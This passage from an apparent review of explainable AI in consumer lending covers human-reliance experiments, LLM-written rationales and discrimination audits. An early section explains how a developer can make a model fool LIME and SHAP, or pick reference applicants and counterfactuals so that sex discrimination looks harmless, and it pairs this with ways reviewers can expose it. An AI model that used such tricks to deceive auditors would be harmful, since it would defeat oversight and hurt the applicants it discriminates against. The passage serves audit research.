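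*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) reports even steadier results for a tree ensemble trained on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016. The model's overall ranking of inputs was almost identical for loans from 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996, although borrowers' card utilisation had shifted considerably. But the study used the same fitted model for both years, and the ranking averages over tens of thousands of loans, so the reasons given for a single applicant could still change from one run to the next.

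### Explanations that hide something

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates while LIME and SHAP report harmless reasons. Broadly, both methods score artificially altered records, and the developer can make the model treat those records differently from real applications. The explanation is then accurate for the altered records but not for the people the lender refuses. A reviewer would have a better chance of detecting this by comparing the model's decisions on real applications.

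A developer can also hide discrimination without altering the model. Bauer and colleagues argue that a lender could choose reference applicants who make a sensitive input look unimportant. They don't test this, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for every woman. If 40% of the reference applicants are women, sex contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 to a woman's score. If all the reference applicants are women, it contributes nothing. Both figures are correct for their reference group, but the second conceals the discrimination. A reviewer could expose it by changing the sex on a woman's record from female to male and scoring it again, which would lower the log-odds by 0.5 whichever reference applicants the lender had chosen.

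A bank can also choose which counterfactuals to show. Bauer and colleagues point out that it could tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have been enough for approval, and leave out that a different sex would have been enough too.

### Accurate explanations, wrong conclusions

Readers can also draw conclusions that an accurate explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), using a request for a higher credit card limit. They trained a small neural network on six inputs from a public data set on home-equity credit lines and presented its output as the likelihood of approval.

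The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: the contribution of each input, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one input varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, participants had to say which inputs mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what would raise the score to 50. None of the three explanations was enough to answer all four questions.

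Participants generally understood what an explanation showed directly. When it didn't contain the answer, they usually worked one out from assumptions of their own:

- Four treated an input's contribution as a guide to which way the input should change.
- Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. The warehouse worker shows why this is wrong, because 90 months in the job would have been enough for approval although time in the job contributes least to his score.
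- All nine judged an input's importance from the shape or steepness of its curve. This is the same confusion as reading a gradient as a contribution.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant wrongly judged importance from the curves, then took it as confirmation when the contributions seemed to match. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

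The researchers therefore built a chatbot that also states what the current explanation cannot show. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either contributions or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it conveys. A second group could ask a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits. The third group's chatbot also pointed out these limits, then offered a second explanation containing the answer. Everyone then took a ten-question test about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

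| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot states limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Contributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The chatbot groups did better on the answerable questions, whereas they should have done worse if the chatbots had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the first group, which may explain some of their improvement. The extra time can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, because they took about equally long.

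Even with the better chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Credit analysts who use explanations every day may do better, although Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which datascientists also misused such tools. The test measured whether people understood the explanations, so it doesn't show whether they would make better lending decisions.

### Rationales written by language models

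A language model can turn a credit file into a fluent paragraph of reasons, which may summarise the scoring model's output or justify a verdict the language model reached itself. In either case, the reasons can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a language model might write that the warehouse worker's short time in the job "suggests an unstable income". His short tenure did raise his score, but the scoring model has no information about his income.

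*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with those of the statistical classifier it was meant to help. The test used 60 simulated mobile-money transactions that were difficult for the classifier, half of them fraudulent. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, could look up each transaction, the classifier's score and its main Shapley values, the accounts' connections and the most similar past cases. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

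The classifier alone was right in 43 of the 60 cases and the language model in 39. They disagreed on eight cases, and the classifier was right in six of those and the language model in two. This doesn't prove that the language model was worse, because with only eight disagreements, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

In all eight disagreements, the classifier leaned towards fraud and the language model labelled the transaction legitimate. Its rationale always cited the transaction's closeness to a legitimate past case, so a reviewer couldn't have used that reason to separate the two good changes from the six bad ones. In one fraudulent transaction, the classifier gave a 68% probability of fraud and the account receiving the money had taken transfers from nine different senders. The language model's rationale included both facts, but it labelled the transaction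 legitimate on the grounds that the nearest legitimate case was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. The language model could have referred any case to a human, but never did.

The error rates don't carry over to credit. The transactions were simulated, Sharma chose difficult cases, and the language model dates from 2024, so newer models may weigh the evidence better. A fraud investigator also judges whether something has already happened, while a credit score estimates the chance of a future default.

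The warning about rationales does apply to credit, because a well-written rationale can accompany a bad decision in any field. Lenders may also give a language model similar past cases to compare. Errors may even be harder to notice in credit, because the outcome of one loan proves little about the decision.

An analyst can still check a rationale against its sources, and software can make this easier. Tiwari's prototype for credit reviewers displays the model's output, the relevant lending policy and the results of database searches separately from the generated summary. But he tested the combined output on only one applicant, and checked only that the expected parts were present and valid, so the test doesn't show how often such summaries are accurate.

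A rationale must also specify which number it explains. For that applicant, the model's raw output was a 90% probability of default, which the system adjusted to 61% to match observed default rates. An explanation of the 90% doesn't fully account for the 61% the reviewer sees.

### Models that people can read directly

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. One argument for this is that a simple explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by more than 40 researchers, makes the same argument.

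This is a strong objection to approximations such as LIME. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, users of LIME need to check how closely its simple formula follows the model. The objection is weaker against Shapley values, which can divide one score exactly among the inputs and aren't meant to reproduce the whole model. However, this division leaves many of an analyst's questions unanswered.

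The usual reply is that complex models predict better, but Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Bauer and colleagues accept that a simple model can do just as well if the real causes of default are simple, but doubt this is common in credit. They argue that simple models often give the same score to borrowers with very different risks. This could particularly hurt self-employed people and those with short credit histories, whose strengths a complex model might detect.

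Tiwari's results show that complexity doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. His model was trained on 1.1 million loans, but on loans from 2018 its squared error was only 4% lower than if it had predicted that year's average default rate for every borrower. In a separate comparison, the same type of model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 69.9% of the time, and 72.0% of the time when it was also given the interest rate, monthly instalment and loan grade. Neither comparison measures the accuracy gap between a complex model and a readable one.

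Even a small gap could matter to a lender. Tiwari's model flagged 5,749 of the 8,867 defaulters in the 2018 data, along with 16,342 people who repaid. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, and gained 100 on each repaid loan and lost 400 on each default, as in the earlier example, it would earn about 1.86 million. A model that caught another 1% of the defaulters without refusing any more good borrowers would add about 35,000, or 2%. To find out whether it is giving up that much, a lender has to train both kinds of model on the same inputs and compare them on later loans.

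A readable model lets the analyst work out the effect of a correction without explanation software. On the scorecard described earlier, the warehouse worker is 159 points short of the cut-off and his two missed payments lower his score by 160, so the analyst can see that he would pass without them. The answer doesn't depend on a random sample or a choice of reference applicants.

This advantage shrinks as the model grows. With 200 overlapping inputs, an analyst could still look up the points for each one but would struggle to see how the inputs work together. A readable model can also omit something important, such as the electrician's maintenance contract. But the analyst can confirm from the scorecard that the contract earned no points, and can then count it in the electrician's favour without counting it twice.

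## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Suppose a lender's system gives a credit analyst 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 80 of them are right. The analyst follows 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 72 correct decisions from following good advice and 8 from rejecting bad advice, or 80 in total. After the lender adds explanations, the analyst follows 95% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, which makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions.

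With explanations, the analyst gets two more decisions right but catches six of the system's errors instead of eight. If the lender employs the analyst to catch errors, the explanations have made things worse. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because an analyst who always followed the recommendations would also get 80 right while catching no errors.

Experiments therefore need to report two rates separately. In this example, overreliance (following wrong advice) rises from 60% to 70%, while underreliance (rejecting right advice) falls from 10% to 5%. Anything that simply makes people follow advice more often will move the two rates in these directions. Accuracy will usually rise too, because most of the advice is right.

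Higher accuracy can cost the lender money. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earned 100 and a default lost 400. If the four extra correct decisions are good loans that the analyst would otherwise have refused, and the two extra missed errors are loans to people who default, the lender gains 400 from the good loans but loses 800 on the defaults.

### Following advice or merely agreeing with it

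An analyst who approves a bad loan that the system recommended might have approved it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched what they had already decided. In many experiments, participants therefore decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. The researchers look at the cases where the advice contradicted the first decision.

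In the example without explanations, the analyst followed 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Suppose the analyst had already made the same mistake alone in 8 of those 12 cases. The analyst's first decision was then right in the other 12 of the 20 cases, and the advice led the analyst to abandon 4 of those right decisions, or 33%. With explanations, the analyst abandoned 6 of the 12, or 50%.

A drawback of the two-stage method is that making a first decision can change how people treat the advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that the longer people spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. A credit analyst usually sees the score from the start, so two-stage experiments may understate the score's influence.

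The number of overrides doesn't show how well an analyst catches a model's errors. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people who follow advice equally often can differ widely in accuracy. For example, if 80 of a model's 100 recommendations are right and the analyst overrides 10, the analyst makes 90 correct decisions if all 10 were wrong, and 70 if all 10 were right.

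### Experiments with loan applications

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, reports an early experiment on lending in which online workers estimated the chance that Lending Club borrowers would default. People did better with an algorithm's estimate than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell when its estimates were likely to be wrong. Some participants saw an explanation, while others made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Spillner and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, note that making an estimate first improved the results.

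Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 121 people, who did not need lending experience. Each decided on 12 Lending Club loans, described by six features such as income, credit score and interest rate. The system's recommendation was right for eight loans and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how much weight the model gave to each feature, and a third saw the profit or loss the model predicted from lending and from refusing.

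| What participants saw | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.0% | about 80% | 65.9% |
| Plus feature weights | 62.5% | about 82% | 66.9% |
| Plus predicted profit or loss | 70.9% | about 84% | 65.5% |

Accuracy is almost the same in every row, although people who saw predicted profits and losses followed more wrong advice. With about 40 people per group, this difference in overreliance could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Most of the difference came from recommendations not to lend. When the screen showed a predicted loss, people followed the recommendation 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for the same loans in the other two groups.

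The feature weights had no visible effect, but they were the same for every applicant, so they were a poor test of explanations for individual scores.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave people much richer explanations. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applicants in two stages, with a system that was right about seven of them. One group received no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds, including Shapley values, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different inputs. Two groups got the same material from a chatbot with fixed menus. For one of these groups, the chatbot also steered people towards the three factors they had named as most important in their first decision. A fifth group could type its own questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4.

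| Explanations | Accuracy | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Menu chatbot that raised the user's own factors | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

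The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the fall in the second column of percentages was significant for every kind of explanation. When the system contradicted their right answers, people without explanations kept more than half of them, while people with the GPT-4 chatbot kept about one in nine. People with explanations did correct more of their own mistakes, but the increase was significant only for the plain menu chatbot.

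Every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the system's advice, which was right 70% of the time. This is why accuracy rose slightly in the groups that followed the advice more often, even though they rejected fewer of its errors.

The explanations also made people overconfident in their understanding of the system. Participants with the dashboard or a menu chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the group without explanations did. The GPT-4 group was the worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the model. He et al. suggest an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works better than they do.

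Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so one person's rate could depend on a single case. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer chatbots may give better explanations, but they may also be more convincing when their advice is wrong.

Cau and Spano compared the four styles of explanation introduced earlier: Shapley values, similar cases, rules and counterfactuals. They assigned 288 people to six equal groups. One group had no help, one saw the system's prediction with its confidence and general accuracy, and the other four saw the same information plus one style of explanation each. After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone decided on eight loan requests. The system was right about five and wrong about three.

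No explanation style had a statistically significant effect on accuracy at the 0.01 threshold, which the researchers had set because they were running several tests. They had expected Shapley values to improve accuracy most, but counterfactuals came closest to the threshold, with p = 0.015. The abstract nevertheless says that counterfactuals improved accuracy, a claim based on exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after the planned tests. A new experiment would have to confirm the improvement before a lender could rely on it.

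The results for individual cases are more troubling, because participants who saw the system's advice followed it more often when it was wrong (77% of the time on average) than when it was right (69%). They followed the three wrong recommendations 72%, 73% and 85% of the time, and the five right ones between 44% and 90% of the time. They decided about 52% of the cases correctly, little better than chance. If they had always followed the system, they would have got 62.5% right.

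The model's displayed confidence may explain part of this. People followed confident advice much more readily, and the researchers had chosen cases where confidence was a bad guide. Two of the three wrong recommendations came with high confidence, and three of the five right ones came with low confidence. But 72% of people also followed the wrong recommendation that came with low confidence. Participants made only one decision per case, so some may have been misled by the same features of the application that caused the model's error.

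Only Green and Chen tested people against actual defaults, which also limits what the other experiments can show about credit decisions. The studies by Cau and Spano and by He and colleagues used the same public dataset, which records whether a lender approved each request but not whether anyone repaid, so a participant who turned down a risky applicant was marked wrong if the original lender had said yes. In the study by Jakubik and colleagues, the correct answer was whichever choice a statistical estimate rated as more profitable. These three studies can show whether explanations make people follow advice that differs from an answer key.

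### Evidence from other tasks

The same pattern appears outside lending. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each might correct the other. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

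Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI on tasks where people alone were better than the AI. In credit, an analyst is most likely to be better than the model when she has information it lacks, such as the electrician's maintenance contract.

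More recent experiments have had similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested feature-based, example-based and combined explanations, and found no evidence that any of them improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results that seem more encouraging, from an experiment with an AI whose advice drew on more than one kind of data. People followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of decisions when they saw only the overall recommendation, 63.9% with written explanations, and 66.9% when they also saw what each kind of data indicated separately.

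But this measure adds the two kinds of good decision together, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. The researchers separated them and found that people in the better-performing groups followed the advice more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so the groups improved by overriding less.

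Few studies measure over- and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) started with 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured them from people's actual decisions. It excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Researchers had designed the methods in these studies to help, but the results were mixed. The methods improved reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Not all of the methods were explanations, and this count gives small studies the same weight as large ones.

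### Do people read the explanations?

Spillner and colleagues compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would drop out, using a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Each person made a prediction alone, saw the system's suggestion and then decided again. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text.

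In the later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who were shown the explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction was a hard test, and the result doesn't show that people were careless about the task. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice as when it didn't. Those who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took their time.

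An analyst who skips the explanation whenever the score confirms her view will save time, but she won't catch the errors that she and the model share. For example, if she accepts the electrician's 90% card utilisation without checking it, and the score relies on the same figure, their agreement gives her no reason to question it.

When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI, about what the AI would have scored on its own.

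The format of the explanation strongly affected whether people changed their minds. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were about five times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and six and a half times as high with text, although all the formats presented the same kind of information. When people with no experience of AI saw the text, they switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are exploratory, but they suggest that the text persuaded people without helping them judge the advice.

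### Can the reader verify the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people reject wrong advice only if it lets them verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze may be hard, but checking a route drawn on the map is easy. Most explanations of AI predictions describe how the model reached its answer, but knowing that doesn't let a reader check whether the answer is right.

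A fact-checking experiment gives this view some support. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research, and could open the two documents the AI had based it on. They overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, and with or without an explanation. People given a written explanation opened the documents less often, but did open them when the explanation seemed inadequate.

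This shows that people want to check the answer itself when they can. It doesn't show on its own that documents help them reject more errors, because the things people find useful don't always improve their decisions.

A credit analyst can't check whether the model's answer is correct. Nothing in the electrician's file can confirm or refute her 24% probability of default, and the outcome of her loan, months or years later, wouldn't settle it either. On Fok and Weld's account, then, an explanation of a credit score can't help the analyst verify it the way the drawn route helps someone verify the answer to the maze.

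An explanation can still help when it points to a specific fact the analyst can check against the documents, such as the warehouse worker's missed payments. It helps less with a question such as whether the model treats self-employed people too harshly.

The loan experiments hardly tested this narrower use. Participants saw the same data fields as the model. They had no bank statements to check these against, and they couldn't phone the applicant or discover that a record belonged to someone else. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations had little chance of helping them. The poor results are therefore good evidence about people who review a score using only the data behind it, but weaker evidence about an analyst who also has the documents.

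### Is checking worth the effort?

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain from checking, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake.

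The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance that a check will find an error that changes the decision, *B* the benefit of correcting it and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

$$qB > c$$

The electrician's false 90% card utilisation came from a missing credit limit. Correcting it lowers her probability of default from 24% to 14%, and a loan at 14% is worth 86 − 56 = 30 to the lender on average. If obtaining a card statement costs 5 in staff time and only one file in 50 contains such an error, the expected benefit of checking is 0.6, so it isn't worth checking every file. But an explanation might show that utilisation decided the refusal, and the analyst might notice that the recorded limit exactly equals the highest balance. If the chance of an error is now one in three, the expected benefit is 10, and the analyst should ask for the statement.

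An explanation can make checking more worthwhile by directing the analyst to the right entry, even if it doesn't make the check easier. A list of twenty contributions without the documents' values beside them helps much less, because she has to work out which ones might be wrong and then look for the evidence.

Checking may be worth less to the analyst than to the lender. The lender gains the 30, while the analyst spends the time and may have a daily target for files. She also gets little feedback, because nobody will tell her if a refusal was a mistake. After a few hundred files, she could easily conclude that checking never finds anything.

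Both accounts fit much of the evidence. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people seemed to be saving effort, since they read least when they expected to learn least. The fact-checking research also suggests that small differences in effort matter. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, and in their first trial sessions people became so absorbed in reading them that they often ignored the AI. In an earlier study they cite, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people opened a link only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

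But saving effort can't be the whole reason. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the GPT-4 group spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group without explanations, yet kept far fewer of their right answers. They put in the effort but had nothing to check the advice against, which fits Fok and Weld's account better. So a lender can't expect analysts to catch more errors simply because they spend longer with an explanation.

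Explanations sometimes do harm, and neither account readily explains why. If people can't check the advice, or don't bother to, an explanation should leave them no worse off. Most likely, people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and then follow its advice without examining it, as earlier research described by Jakubik and colleagues suggests. That would fit the high rates of switching with text explanations and the especially poor results with the GPT-4 chatbot. No loan experiment described here tested this directly, for example by giving some participants a fluent explanation with no relevant content.

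### People with little at stake

The main limitation of this research is that most participants were lay people with little to gain or lose. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The payments were also small. Cau and Spano paid £2.70 for a study that took 18 minutes on average, or 15 pence a minute, plus a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision in the main session. Someone who spent an extra minute correcting a wrong answer would have earned less than by spending that minute on another study at the same rate. Jakubik and colleagues paid 4 cents for each correct decision, about as much as participants earned for 16 seconds of work. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, these participants had almost no financial reason to check anything.

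Professional analysts have more reason to check than lay people do, and they know what an ordinary application looks like. A lay person may not notice that a credit limit equal to the highest balance is suspicious. But analysts work under time pressure, and the experiments may overstate how alert they would be. The system's advice was wrong in 30–38% of the cases in the three recent loan experiments, and two of the three gave participants practice cases that showed them when it was wrong. An analyst who sees a clear error in one file out of a hundred, and seldom learns about the ones she missed, has much less reason to expect another. Experiments with working loan officers, described in a later section, are better evidence of the combined effect of these differences.

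## Which kinds of error does an explanation reveal?

The loan experiments described so far measured how often people rejected wrong advice, but didn't separate the results by type of error. An analyst might challenge a score because of a false entry, a missing fact, an unusual applicant, a fault in the model or a misapplied policy. An explanation describes only how the model got from its inputs to the score, so it helps with some of these more than others. For example, it can list a false entry that the model used, but it can't show that a relevant fact was missing from the inputs.

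### False data and faulty logic

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK, published an experiment that separates errors in the data from errors in the model's logic. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to judge decisions on credit card applications. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), they had planned for that number, with 2,215 participants for each of four explanations, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the smallest they considered meaningful.

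Participants imagined that they had applied for a card. Each person judged five decisions in random order. For every decision, they saw the applicant's profile, which they had to treat as true, along with the outcome and one kind of explanation. They could accept the decision or challenge it, and they earned money for correct answers. The instructions included a warning that the algorithm could make mistakes.

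Each participant saw one of these explanations throughout:

- The data list gave all six items available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. It didn't show which items the algorithm had used.
- The feature list gave only the items the algorithm had used for this applicant, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt.
- The combined list added the sources and averages to the feature list.
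- The combined list with a rule also stated the exact rule behind the decision, for example to reject anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past 24 months.

The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within a year. It made one correct approval, one correct refusal and three wrong refusals. In the first wrong refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the profile showed none. In the second, the applicant did have one, and the algorithm refused him for that alone, although he earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of his credit limit. In the third, the applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored her income and refused her because of a late payment, heavy card use and a low share of debt paid off.

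The table shows the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly with the data list, and how many percentage points higher or lower this was with the other explanations.

| Decision | Data list | Feature list | Combined list | Combined list with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
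| Refusal based on one item alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Showing people what the algorithm had used helped them find the false entry but made them worse at recognising bad logic. The two-point gain on false data was statistically significant but below the five points the researchers had set as meaningful. However, 92% of people already caught the error with the data list, which left little room for improvement. The gain reduced the share who missed it by about a third.

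The losses on faulty logic were much larger. Adding the rule to the list lowered correct judgements by 12 points for the refusal based on one item and by 5 points for the refusal that ignored income. It didn't help people with any of the five decisions.

People who challenged a decision also had to choose a reason. This matters because anyone contesting a score has to give grounds. Among those who challenged the decision based on false data, 69% of the data-list group and 80% of the feature-list group correctly said that the algorithm had the wrong information. Among those who challenged the refusal that ignored income, 61% of the data-list group and 41% of the feature-list group gave the right reason. Multiplying these figures by the share who challenged each decision gives the share of all participants who challenged it for the right reason. For the false data, this was about 64% with the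 data list and 76% with the feature list. For the ignored income, it was about 31% with the data list and 16% with the feature list.

When the algorithm ignored the £280,000 income, more people concluded that something was wrong with the data list, which showed the income next to an average of about £43,000, than with the feature list. This is surprising because the feature list contained better evidence of the problem. Income wasn't among its four items, so anyone who compared the list with the profile could have worked out that the algorithm hadn't used it. People with the data list couldn't know this.

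Belton and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its own logic, when they should have asked whether the logic made sense. This would explain why the rule did so much harm. If the rule is to reject anyone with a debt collection account, and the applicant has one, the decision looks correct. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because they didn't design the experiment to test it.

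The explanations taught people something about the algorithm. Of those shown the data list, 67% could identify the item that mattered most, and this share was 16 to 18 percentage points higher with each of the other explanations. People who saw those other explanations were also 4 to 6 points more likely to feel confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision, but they were less likely to object when the algorithm's logic was bad.

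The size of these effects is uncertain because each kind of error appeared in only one case, and another example might have given a different result. No group judged the decisions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four is better than none. The two errors in logic are also debatable. The researchers counted them as errors because the decisions differed from their own predictions, which were not checked against real borrowers' repayments. A cautious lender might well refuse someone with a recent late payment who is using 80% of a £2,000 limit, whatever her income.

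### Would credit analysts do better?

Participants knew the profile was true, so they could find the false entry by comparing two records on the same screen. An analyst usually starts with only one record, as with the warehouse worker's missed payments, and has to suspect the entry before looking for a second. Analysts would therefore probably catch far fewer than 92% of false entries in practice.

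Analysts could be better or worse than members of the public at spotting faulty logic. An experienced analyst has seen how borrowers with one old collection account usually behave, and might recognise that the algorithm gives such an account too much weight. But an analyst also works with lending rules every day and may have to follow them, so could be even more inclined than a member of the public to check only that a rule was followed.

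The experiment also tested only wrong refusals. An applicant who benefits from a mistake has little reason to report it, so the lender will often learn of a wrong approval only if the analyst finds it. None of the five cases shows how well an explanation would help the analyst find one.

### Discrimination

A model can discriminate directly, by using a trait such as sex as an input, or through a proxy, an input correlated with the trait. An accurate list of each input's contribution to the score will include sex if the model uses it, but a proxy appears under its own name and may look harmless.

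Suppose a model doesn't use sex as an input but adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default for part-time workers, who make up 60% of the women applying and 20% of the men. This raises women's log-odds by 0.3 on average and men's by 0.1. But a woman and a man who both work part-time, and whose records otherwise match, get the same score and the same explanation. Changing the sex on one record, which would expose direct discrimination, doesn't change the score. A reviewer can find the average difference between women and men only by comparing many applicants.

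Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice each kind of bias. They took loan records from Prosper, an online lending marketplace, and assigned each borrower an invented gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then trained some models that used gender directly and others that used the borrower's university, which could indicate gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

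The 350 participants, all in the US, predicted whether applicants would repay on time. Each participant saw the model's predictions for ten applicants, which favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Nobody mentioned fairness until the participants had finished these ten cases. The table shows how the results changed with the chart.

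| Effect of the explanation | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as fair, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| Women predicted to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men predicted to repay | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
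| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

The explanation made people more aware of direct bias, but not of bias through a proxy. In both cases, it led them to predict repayment for fewer women. People who could see that the model was penalising women still moved closer to its predictions. Their accuracy rose because the researchers had made the women in these data less likely to repay, so following the model's bias produced more correct answers.

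Participants' comments suggest how a proxy can go unnoticed. One participant, who saw a chart that gave the applicant's college a negative contribution, justified a prediction of late payment with a respectable-sounding reason, writing that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". But the researchers had chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings.

After the first ten cases, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. They also told some people in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. Among people with the chart, predictions of repayment for women then rose by 7 points after the general warning alone and by 10 points when they also learned about the colleges. People without the chart became more likely to call the model unfair when they learned about the colleges, but their decisions didn't become significantly more equal.

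People who had both explanations and warnings were no more even-handed than people who had neither, so the warnings mainly offset the harm from the explanations. Everyone received a warning between the two rounds, so practice could also account for some of the change. The result therefore doesn't show that a lender should combine explanations with warnings.

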